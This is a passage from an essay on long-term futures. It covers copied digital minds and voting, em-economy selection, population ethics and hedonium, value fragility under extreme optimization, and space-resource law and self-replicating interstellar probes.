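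This objection is correct. The claim about efficiency has to rest on other items, such as a low cost of living, and according to the critique, the paper gives little argument for those. But a large number of copies would be enough to cause the voting and welfare problems, even if each copy cost as much to support as a human and enjoyed life no more than a human does.

Shulman and Bostrom look for acceptable repairs by asking what people would do if humans had the same abilities. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, governments would probably restrict the practice, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to put up enough money for the child's needs first. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might require them to share their vote with their copies. An original and its copies would then have one vote in total, so each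 of the 1,048,576 copies in the example would have about a millionth of a vote.

A rule that gives a million copies one vote to share works well on the day of copying, when they agree about everything. Thirty years later they may have different friends, jobs and politics, and each would have practically no vote. Identical twins also begin as near-duplicates, and each gets a full vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's, who is subject to laws but has no say in them. It argues that she would seem to have the same interest in political participation as anyone else. If so, making a million Emmas share one vote would wrong nearly all of them once they had become different people.

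A constitution could instead grant each copy a full vote after 18 years of separate life. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human would live through 18 years in less than a week, so the rule would have to count calendar years. But a patient party could still make a million copies now and win an election 18 years later. The rule also wouldn't cover minds designed from scratch to hold the opinions their maker wants, because they aren't copies of anyone. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

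Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, also doubt that human rights can simply be extended to AIs. They argue that an AI could in principle be a person without feelings, provided it had a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life. But artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time and in what they need to go on existing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour accepting such AIs as persons while rethinking what the two kinds of person would owe each other.

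US state laws against AI personhood take a simpler approach, since an AI that isn't a legal person can't claim a vote. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes these laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for scientific review, so they would apply unchanged to any future digital mind. Most citizens might accept this. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert guessed that ten years after the first digital mind is created, 30% of citizens would want digital minds to have civil rights beyond basic protection from harm. Even without votes, however, digital minds could change society by competing with humans for work.

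### Selection without a selector

The ability to copy minds would be exogenous because it could arrive whether or not a steward wanted it, but its consequences would look more like those of optimization. Suppose one kind of mind doubles every day and another doubles every two days. If they start with equal numbers, the first kind makes up 99.9% of the population after 20 days. The population has moved to an extreme, as it would if someone had selected minds for their number of copies, even though nobody did.

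Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy that works this way. His "ems" are emulations of human brains. Suppose an em accountant earns $30 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Making more copies is profitable until competition between them has pushed the wage down almost to $1. Human accountants can earn far more than they need to survive because it takes decades to raise and train new ones, whereas ems could fill every vacancy in days. Hanson therefore expects most ems to earn near-subsistence wages and to work most of the time. Most would be temporary copies that end after a short task, while humans would live comfortably on the margins of the em economy.

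Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that most ems would descend from the few hundred humans who are most productive in the em world. That is roughly one person in twenty million, a much stronger selection than picking the best of 1,000 options. No one would have to intend this selection or know in advance which traits would win. Among today's workers, productivity is loosely connected with a good life, since exhausted and miserable people often work badly, but that connection might not hold among minds selected this strongly.

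Hanson infers how ems would behave from how humans typically behave, but an objection published by Econlib (2016) is that typical humans wouldn't have any em descendants. Employers would presumably copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who hardly have a personal life and never complain. Most of the detail in Hanson's picture would then be roughly the opposite of the truth. If this objection is right, it also suggests that selection is even more powerful than he supposed.

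A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of a book by Bostrom, thought such extreme devotion would be unnecessary, because employers would only need people who agree to have low-paid copies made of themselves. Egoists who don't care what happens to a copy would readily consent, and the commenter suspected that many such people already exist. This makes the scenario easier to reach but no less worrying, because the person who consents isn't the one who has to do the work. Bostrom and Shulman similarly warn that consent can't reliably protect AIs if one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

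How far selection could change copied minds depends partly on how well engineers can edit them. Hanson argues that ems (emulated human brains) would keep most human desires, including ones that no longer serve a purpose, because they would inherit a mental design that evolution left tangled. If engineers learned to separate its parts, competition could remove whatever didn't make a mind more productive. A summary of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 18* describes the extreme case, an advanced civilization of unconscious workers with nobody there to benefit from it.

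Copies of an accountant could also try to keep their wages high by agreeing to limit their numbers, as a trade union might. But the agreement would have to bind every copy, including any stolen ones, and a rival group could still offer to work for less. A government could impose limits on everyone, and the low wages Hanson predicts depend on governments not doing so.

AI has since advanced mainly through language models instead of scanned brains, which makes *The Age of Em* less useful as a forecast. But its argument about wages applies to any worker who can be copied for less than the worker earns, whether or not the copy comes from a scanned brain.

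### A steward that stands back

If minds can be copied in minutes, a steward that cautiously avoids interfering with who reproduces would reduce its own optimization pressure, but competition would then determine which minds multiply. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run". Not interfering is wise among humans, because attempts to control who has children have an ugly history and human populations change slowly enough for people to adapt.

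Waiting for clear evidence of a problem would be dangerous too. In the earlier example, the copies have about 3% of the vote on day 15 and a majority on day 20. They could then vote down any limit on copying. The steward couldn't easily undo its mistake either, because restoring the old balance might mean deleting a million citizens.

Active control has its own dangers. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, which would include monitoring private computers. To protect privacy, they suggest digital inspectors that report whether a crime is taking place and then discard their memories of the search. Even so, if a steward with this access also decided which minds could multiply, it would be choosing the future electorate. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the even more active policy of creating a supermajority of happy digital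 minds that want to protect humans. They leave open whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's agreement before that mind exists.

A uniform limit on copying would require fewer judgements about which minds are best, and no theory of the ideal population. If every digital mind could make one copy every 25 years, whatever its opinions or earnings, one mind would take 500 years to become a million, instead of 20 days. Selection would continue, because minds that used their full allowance would outnumber those that didn't, but people would have time to notice and respond. The steward would have to enforce the limit strictly, since a single mind that escaped it could undo the effect within weeks.

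Strict enforcement would matter even if humans were willing to give up nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could have 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans might find this more than 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so rich. The forum critique points out that the paper doesn't explain the 90% figure, which presumably assumes that extra wealth matters little to people who already have plenty. Shulman and Bostrom see a greater difficulty in making such a bargain last once digital minds outnumber humans. If the steward merely stood back, humans would have to rely on the new majority to keep honouring it.

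## A universe arranged for the most happiness

If a steward did not intervene in the creation of digital minds, competition would determine which of them filled the future. A steward could instead choose the population by converting all the matter it could reach into whatever minds yield the most happiness per unit of resource. This is the standard example of extremity driven by optimization.

Everyday decisions give little warning of how a value proxy might fail under extreme optimization. Suppose most people score about 70 on a welfare scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a reform raises everyone to 72 without changing who exists. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of welfare, and average utilitarians, who want the highest average, both approve. They agree about every such reform because, in a fixed population, the average is the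 total divided by a constant.

Now suppose technology lets the steward create people, and it has two options:

| | 10 billion lives at 80 | 1 trillion lives at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 8 × 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Average welfare | 80 | 1 |

The total view favours the trillion lives that are barely worth living, a verdict philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. The average view favours the ten billion excellent ones. An average utilitarian loses more if the other view is followed. Choosing the ten billion lives still gives 80% of the highest available total, but choosing the trillion gives only 1/80 of the highest available average.

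A much smaller difference in values can also reverse the choice. On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.20, the trillion lives still have the higher total value, 8.00 × 10¹¹ against 7.98 × 10¹¹, but with a threshold of 0.21 they have the lower one. Nobody could learn which threshold is right from decisions like the first one, because subtracting the same amount from everyone's score doesn't change how the options rank when the population is fixed.

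The trillion lives require both new technology to make them possible and strong optimization to select them. A steward that accepted the first option that improved on the present might settle for the ten billion lives at 80. On the average view, the error in the four-way comparison would then be zero in three cells and 79 in the fourth, where new technology and strong optimization occur together, so the error would come entirely from their interaction.

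The example is simpler than a real case would be. The steward optimizes hardest when searching everything that technology allows to find the trillion-life option, not when choosing between the final two, so restraint at the final choice might come too late. Competition among copied minds could also produce vast numbers of poor lives even without a steward.

### Minds designed for well-being

The trillion lives would fit the same budget as the ten billion if each cost a hundredth as much to support. The total view favors spending the budget on such lives once each costs less than an eightieth as much. But the search would continue past lives barely worth living. If engineers could build a mind with a welfare of 80 at a hundredth of the cost, the same budget would produce 80 times as much total welfare as the trillion poor lives.

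Shulman and Bostrom explain why such designs might be possible. They start from the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose. The philosopher Robert Nozick used it in 1974 to argue against utilitarianism. Human pleasure has built-in limits that a designer could loosen. For example, hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom dulls pleasures that they repeat too often.

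A designer might also create pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or sexual encounter offers a comparable gain. Evolution would therefore have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and engineers would not have to preserve that imbalance. This argument is speculative, and nobody has built such a mind.

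The ideal design depends on what well-being is. If it consists of pleasure, the steward should make hedonium, which is resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium* traces the term to a 2012 essay by Shulman. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, the steward could make minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and one that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. If well-being also includes goods such as friendship, the steward could break friendship down into loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, then reassemble these in the form that uses the fewest resources.

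Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that these three accounts of well-being give similar advice today. Money, education and health usually help people on all three accounts, and people are usually happier when they get what they want. But a universe of blissful machines without friends or projects would be nearly ideal on the first account and could be almost worthless on the third.

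### Value fragility

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that when two value systems differ even slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will have quite low value according to the other. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who argued that losing one dimension of human value can make the whole future worthless. One of his examples is a future in which minds never get bored and replay a single perfect experience forever. But Shulman and Bostrom count freedom from boredom among the advantages of digital minds, so the future Yudkowsky considers worthless could be close to ideal for others, and Carlsmith has friends who would endorse it.

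Extremal Goodhart comes closest to a formal argument. If extreme optimization completely breaks the correlation between two value systems, knowing that a universe has the highest possible score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. The best guess for the second score is then the score of a universe picked at random, and random arrangements of matter are mostly worthless to anyone who cares about happiness.

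The weak step in the argument is the claim that the correlation disappears "completely". Carlsmith acknowledges that someone needs to explain when and why this happens, and the calculations with reward models showed that it depends on the error. In the population example, choosing by the average view still achieved 80% of the value possible on the total view. With a wider range of options, it would have achieved far less, because an average utilitarian could be content with one supremely happy person in an otherwise empty galaxy.

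Fragility could divide people who agree about nearly everything. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians with slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure. One wants to fill the universe with "hedonium-1" and another with "hedonium-2", and each regards the other's universe as little better than paperclips, the usual example of a worthless goal for an AI. But people who disagree now might agree after long reflection, and then fragility would not divide them. Carlsmith thinks slightly different versions of one person would often converge, and says he wouldn't be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great.

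He also describes three kinds of value that escape the problem:

- Some values need few resources. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be satisfied with almost any future that a paperclip maximizer creates, though the maximizer will not return the compliment.
- Some values aim mainly at avoiding harm. A person who cares only about preventing suffering has little objection to a universe of paperclips or bare rock.
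- Some agents care about how things go by other people's standards. A hedonium maker with enough of this concern would leave others room to pursue what they value.

The third exception depends on how much the others want. A small share of the universe could satisfy people who want long, pleasant lives on Earth, but would give a rival hedonium maker only a small share of the possible value.

### Mild optimization and competing agents

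Value fragility is a claim about what happens if someone optimizes intensely. Carlsmith treats whether anyone will do so as a separate question, and he doubts the usual assumption that any sufficiently intelligent agent will maximize something without limit. An agent might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources. It might care mostly about the near future, or about keeping promises and following rules, which are hard to express as a score for whole universes.

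Carlsmith thinks that whether mild optimization would do the same damage depends on how different the values are. Even half-hearted pursuit of paperclips creates little that people care about, because paperclips were never close to human values. When values start out similar, as with the total and average views, mild pursuit tends to produce similar behaviour, and optimization has to be somewhat extreme to break the correlation. He regards exactly how extreme as an open question.

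He also raises a puzzle about restraint. Moral uncertainty aside, it's hard to see how a less optimized future could be desirable, since "less optimized" seems to mean "worse". The puzzle goes away if the steward is using a value proxy, because a future that scores lower on the proxy may in fact be better. The steward can know that this is likely without knowing which futures are the exceptions. If the steward had the right values and no uncertainty about them, restraint would only make the future worse.

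Carlsmith finds no strong reason to think that a balance of power would protect the future, though many people hope it would. Several powerful agents might divide the universe and each optimize its own part, filling one region with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks. To someone who values none of these, the result is no better than a universe of paperclips. Rivals might stop each agent from pursuing the last few percent of its goal, but each would still do the best it could within those limits. He thinks agents that have to deal with one another might produce something healthier, though he can't say how.

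Ordinary societies offer some support for the hope. Other people vastly outnumber a selfish person with unusual tastes and could take everything that person owns, but laws and customs normally let the person keep a home and an income. This protects modest wants, but it does little for someone who wants happiness on the largest possible scale, because a comfortable house is worth almost nothing for that goal compared with a galaxy.

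### Learned values and learned faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether small errors in an AI's values would be catastrophic. People's values differ, perhaps even after any amount of reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore occupy a region instead of a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future under its control would be no worse in expectation than one controlled by some other human. The important question is therefore how close an AI's values need to be, and Grace notes that nobody knows.

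The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. People's values may seem compatible partly because nobody has ever had the power to rearrange galaxies. A human with that power might also be dangerous, and then an AI that was only as good as a human would not be good enough. Grace partly anticipates this objection, saying that anyone who fears such a human should worry about problems more general than AI.

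Grace's second argument is that an AI that learned values from many examples might get them slightly wrong everywhere without leaving anything out. In Yudkowsky's examples, a whole component of value, such as boredom, is missing. Human faces are fragile by the same standard, because a face without a nose no longer looks right. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do.

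But generating a typical face is different from finding the image that a face detector scores highest. That search could produce something grotesque even if the detector is nearly always right about photographs. Optimizing too hard against a reward model exposes the same weakness. People are also better judges of faces than of whole societies. If human teachers label an attractive but terrible world as good, an AI that learns perfectly from them will repeat the mistake.

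Some researchers answer that a sensible agent would never perform the second task. People who value friendship don't search for whoever would most strongly trigger their idea of a friend. They consider the people they meet, and their values influence which ones they get to know. An AI's values could likewise guide its choice among plans without becoming a score to maximize. Grace makes a related point about systems that tend to produce a result without seeking it everywhere. A robot that followed many simple rules could keep a house tidy without looking for strange new ways to tidy it. Such systems may also sell well, because employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

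This is a good reason to doubt that every advanced AI will behave like an extreme optimizer. It doesn't apply to the steward in this example, which does search everything it can reach for the highest score, so the disagreement is largely about whether anyone will build such a steward. Familiar rules are enough for keeping a house tidy, but a civilization facing new kinds of mind might need new ideas about value, and a system that only follows familiar rules would not look for them.

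### The case against restraint

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a pleasant, free and prosperous future probably isn't nearly as good as the best one. If it were, restraint would seem to sacrifice little. They call a future mostly great if it is at least half as good as the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is half as good as the best feasible one if getting it for certain is as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and near-term extinction.

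Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with peace, continuing discovery and a restored natural world. They think it could still lose most of the value available. It might be far too small, mistreat digital minds or ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. It might accept some suffering for the sake of freedom when suffering matters much more than people suppose. Wealth wouldn't automatically correct these mistakes, and the inhabitants might never notice them. They conclude that a society that did reach a near-best future "must have deliberately optimised towards it".

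On this view, a cautious steward could make a catastrophic mistake while everyone thanked it. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the introduction to the series that includes the essay, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If we round these figures to 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while doubling the value of a surviving future would raise it to 16%.

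Moorhouse warns against reading these fractions as contempt for ordinary happiness. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (April 2026), he says that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be wildly better than the world today, and that all the joy and discovery in that future would be real.

### How narrow is the target?

In one argument for a narrow target, the value of the future is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on any one of them makes the whole product low. *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Their product averages only 0.03, even though each factor averages 0.5.

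That result depends heavily on how the factors combine. The table compares the essay's model with two alternatives. Its last column gives the chance of a future at least half as good as one at the 99.9th percentile, the essay's cut-off in this illustration.

| How five factors combine | Expected value | Chance of a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, always equal to one another | 0.17 | 13% |
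| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 69% |

If strengths can compensate for weaknesses, most futures are mostly great. In reality, strengths can probably compensate for some weaknesses but not others. Freedom can't make up for a total absence of happiness, but a little less diversity may not ruin a happy world. The middle row matters because good institutions could improve many factors at once. A society that reasons well about digital minds might also reason well about suffering, which would make a great future more likely without a steward forcing each factor to its maximum.

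Shulman draws a different lesson in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay. If value depends on very many factors, fixing one still leaves most of them wrong, so effort may raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth. He thinks it would be more valuable to protect worlds that are already likely to get things right. MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors. With five, perfecting one raises the expected value from 0.03 to 0.06, a worthwhile gain. With 100, doubling the expected value achieves practically nothing.

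The more systematic argument starts from how value grows with resources. On linear views, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about a 20-billionth of the value possible. To come close to the best outcome, a society would also have to use its resources for the right things. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of matter to be far better than nearly all the others, as a few books sell far more than the rest. Their evidence includes a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence for a claim about all possible minds, but the general idea is plausible.

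With such a distribution, a hard search for the best uses would be worthwhile, but only if the steward can recognize them. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe heavy tails in *value*, which would make extreme scores more informative, whereas the earlier calculations concerned heavy tails in a proxy's *error*. They give reasons to expect value to have a heavy tail but don't compare it with the tail of the error.

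Linear views also conflict with common sense. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that putting an upper limit on value, a natural response, rarely makes the target broader. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is such a tiny part that the view is almost linear in practice.

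The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, and be low enough that a common-sense utopia around one star would get more than halfway to it. If the view then counts good and bad things separately, a spacefaring civilization must avoid almost every bad thing. There are roughly 10²² stars within reach, so if a civilization puts one part in 10²² of its resources into bad things, it creates a star's worth of misery. That misery gets more than halfway to the corresponding limit on badness, and no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for it.

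A view that subtracts bad from good before applying the limit is less demanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that, on such a view, a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery cancel out, so adding one happy solar system turns a worthless future into a mostly great one. A commenter on the summary suggested avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that grows ever more slowly. If that function is the square root, the ten billion lives at 80 count for eight times as much as the trillion at 1. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump but said it has other faults, including a tendency to favour near-term extinction.

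The essay makes a good case that every broad-target view has unattractive consequences, but linear views have them too. The essay also assumes that any two futures are comparable, which it calls "a very substantive assumption". One could reasonably object that a universe of bliss and a thriving human civilization are too different for either to be worth a definite fraction of the other, in which case the value lost through restraint can't be calculated.

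### What a narrow target implies for a steward

Even if great futures are a narrow target, maximizing a proxy may not be the way to hit it. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how often great futures would arise if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best. If the answer is "rarely", someone has to try harder, but that doesn't settle how hard a steward should push its present measure of value. A narrower target means that a cautious steward loses more by settling for comfort, but it also makes an ambitious steward with slightly wrong values more likely to miss.

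Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options that resemble restraint and all-out effort. The safer one gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with 5% each for a near-best future and extinction. The bolder one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, 20% for extinction and 10% for a dystopia. Their illustrative values set the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0. Counting "near-best" as 1 and "dystopia" as the worst feasible future gives these expected values:

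| View of value | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safer option | Bolder option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limited above and below | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limited above only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Only the first view favours boldness. Someone unsure which view is right can't simply average the rows, because a unit of value may not mean the same thing on each view. Moorhouse and MacAskill try several ways of putting the views on a common scale. One strongly favours the safer option, another slightly favours it, and a third strongly favours the bolder one. They find the last two more plausible than the first but draw no firm conclusion.

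The comparison also depends heavily on the 70% chance of success, and value fragility is a reason to doubt that figure. Suppose the risk of dystopia stays at 10% and the remaining probability goes to extinction. With no limits on value, the bolder option is better as long as its chance of success exceeds about 15%. With both upper and lower limits, the chance would have to exceed 87%, and with only an upper limit, no chance of success would be enough.

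A steward might also have moral reasons to refuse a gamble, even if it would be glad to see the gamble succeed. Moorhouse and MacAskill separate the value of a prospect from the rightness of choosing it, since it may be wrong to take enormous risks on other people's behalf. Deliberate effort also doesn't have to involve a gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill list locking in unreflective values among the ways to lose most of the future, so a steward could work hard to find out what is valuable while leaving most of the universe's matter as it is.

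## Settling space

A steward that leaves most of the universe's matter alone preserves little if someone else uses it. Settlement would also put the arrangements people use to live together under unfamiliar conditions. These arrangements assume that governments can consult and oversee the people they govern, that people who want the same resource are neighbours who can see what the others are taking and bargain over it, and that people can correct their mistakes later.

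These assumptions support some common value proxies, including two that have worked tolerably on Earth. An election result is a decent proxy for consent because the losers can complain and vote again in a few years. "Whoever uses it first may keep it" is a decent proxy for a fair claim as long as each user takes little and leaves plenty for others.

### Signal delays

No message can travel faster than light, so distance limits how quickly anyone can consult, judge or intervene. The last column applies to digital minds that run a thousand times faster than humans.

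| | One-way signal | Question and answer | How long the answer seems to take for a fast digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 to 31 days |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |
| Width of the galaxy | 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 200 million years |

The distance to Mars would be awkward but manageable for humans. Settlers could vote in an Earth election and learn the result the same evening. A court on Earth could hear a witness on Mars, though when the planets are farthest apart, asking a hundred questions and waiting for each answer would take 75 hours. Enforcement would have to be local, because ships from Earth take months. European empires governed colonies months away by sail, usually by giving a governor wide powers.

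A message from Earth takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, so a president on Earth with a four-year term would leave office before settlers there received her first order. An appeal court on Earth would wait eight and a half years for the answer to each question it sent them. Police travelling from Earth at half the speed of light would arrive nearly 13 years after a crime, since they would have to wait for the news and then travel for 8.5 years.

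Sending a question across the galaxy and getting an answer would take about forty times as long as writing has existed. A galaxy-wide election would be meaningless, because the candidates would be long dead when the votes arrived. Distant courts could apply the same legal code but could never hear each other's appeals, and the only police would be those who had travelled with the settlers.

Each settlement could still govern itself, and many settlers would prefer that, but oversight between settlements would fail. A settlement could torture digital minds or build weapons for years before anyone else found out. A guest on a podcast by the careers organization 80,000 Hours argued that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so we might want to decide some things for all our descendants while we still share a planet. But descendants who discovered a mistake in those decisions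 might be unable to correct it everywhere.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The present law is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article II bars countries from appropriating the Moon or anywhere else in outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Other articles are harder to apply over long distances. States must give their companies "continuing supervision" and must let other parties to the treaty visit their lunar stations after reasonable notice. This is feasible on the Moon, which is little more than a light-second away, but a supervisor on Earth would see what a company at the nearest star was doing four years earlier. Any state can also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

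The treaty doesn't settle whether a company that can't own a crater may own the ice it digs out. At sea, nobody owns the open ocean, but a crew owns the fish it catches. According to Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon*, a 2015 US law similarly lets Americans own what they extract while disclaiming sovereignty over the place it came from. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles, also state that extracting resources doesn't amount to claiming territory. International Business Times Australia's *Who Owns the Moon?* puts the number of signatories at 76, including 17 that joined in 2026. The rival Moon Agreement of 1979 would have an international body manage mining for everyone's benefit, but only 17 countries accepted it, none of them a major space power.

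The United Nations had not resolved the question by late 2026. In July 2025, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) listed a clause permitting extraction among the points on which countries had no common understanding. The clause still had that status in October, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). The working group then scheduled up to six more meetings and set 2027 as its target for consensus, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. A tidier draft followed in September 2026, but Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026) describes it as non-binding and still open to negotiation.

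The parent committee has 110 member states and decides only by consensus. According to Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, it could not even adopt a report of its own session in June 2026 or agree to hold a space summit in 2027. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, thought major new agreements on space were likely by about 2027, which now looks optimistic. The United States and China both plan bases near the Moon's south pole, and in September President Trump posted that "The Moon Is Ours".

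The delay is partly because little is at stake so far. Bleddyn Bowen, a professor of astropolitics quoted in Antena 3's *Cine deține Luna?*, says that nobody knows how much of any resource the Moon holds or has a cost-effective way to extract it, and that everyone is content with a grey area for now. While nobody could take much from space, a ban on claiming territory was a good proxy for preventing any country from dominating it. Machines that could mine a whole planet would make the ban a poor proxy, because a country could use them to dominate space without claiming any territory.

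### One willing settler

Space can be settled without a steward that wants to fill the universe. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) point out that a civilization stays at home only if everyone able to leave wants to stay, or if those who want to stay can stop the rest. They name groups that might leave, including utilitarians who want to spread value, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and criminals or oppressed people who want to escape.

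Suppose 1,000 groups are able to settle space, and each has a 0.5% chance of trying, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries is 99.3%. With ten capable groups, it would be 5%. The number of capable groups may therefore matter more than how strongly any of them wants to go.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that leaving could come to require very few resources. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet and throw material into space, where it becomes solar collectors that orbit the Sun and beam back energy for more mining. Each batch takes five years to process, but the power grows exponentially, so the machines use up Mercury in 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers then fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other machines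 from local rock. In most versions of the plan, the probe also carries a rocket for slowing down. On arrival, the replicators build new collectors and launch probes to the surrounding stars.

The table gives the time for which the launches would need the collectors' entire output.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-ton replicators |
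|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the paper's title are thus the slowest case for the lightest machine. The 30-gram figure is extrapolated from nature, where an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak. The 500-ton figure comes from a cautious design published in 1980. Using the heavier figure makes the time almost 17 million times longer.

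A small group could launch a single probe, however, rather than try to reach every galaxy. By these figures, launching a fusion probe with a 30-gram replicator takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, roughly three years of the world's present energy use. The collectors around the Sun would supply that in 14 microseconds. In a civilization with that much energy, a group with no interest in maximizing anything could start a settlement as a hobby.

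If extraction isn't appropriation under the treaty, a company might take Mercury apart and own all the pieces without anyone having claimed the planet, although general duties to respect other countries' interests would still apply. Freeland and Ahmed's draft included a possible rule against destroying a celestial body, but countries had no common understanding on that either.

### Early claims on resources

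MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the first contest to be over resources inside the Solar System. Earth receives only about two-billionths of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually become far larger than industry on Earth. They compare this contest with the expansion of Russia, which used better military technology to increase its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from that land. In space, a country or company could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer.

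Exponential growth is enough to produce this result. If two countries' space industries double every year and one starts three years earlier, it stays eight times as large as the other. When they have claimed everything, the country that started first holds 89%. A modest wish to keep growing leads to this extreme outcome, even if neither country searches for one.

Even more could be at stake in settling other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely.

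### Doubts about the argument

Nobody has built a replicator that can live off an asteroid, or a rocket that can stop a probe moving at half the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of the plan. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. The same formula gives only one or two probes for a neighbouring galaxy, so dust could prevent settlement of the whole reachable universe but still allow settlement of nearby galaxies.

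The absence of visible aliens is another reason for doubt. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes at half the speed of light could have reached us from over 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. None seem to have come. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, or settlement may be much harder than it looks. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that no civilization can sustain exponential expansion, though slower-growing ones may exist.

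Fewer groups may have a motive to send probes than the argument assumes. Profit might motivate someone to mine an asteroid, but an investor would wait millions of years for a return from another galaxy. *Resource extraction in outer space* suggests that only states may be able to fund the long-term research that mining needs. If the same is true of probes, the number of groups able to send them could be closer to ten than to a thousand. This objection is good for the coming decades but weaker for a civilization with a billion times today's energy, where others might also be able to fund probes.

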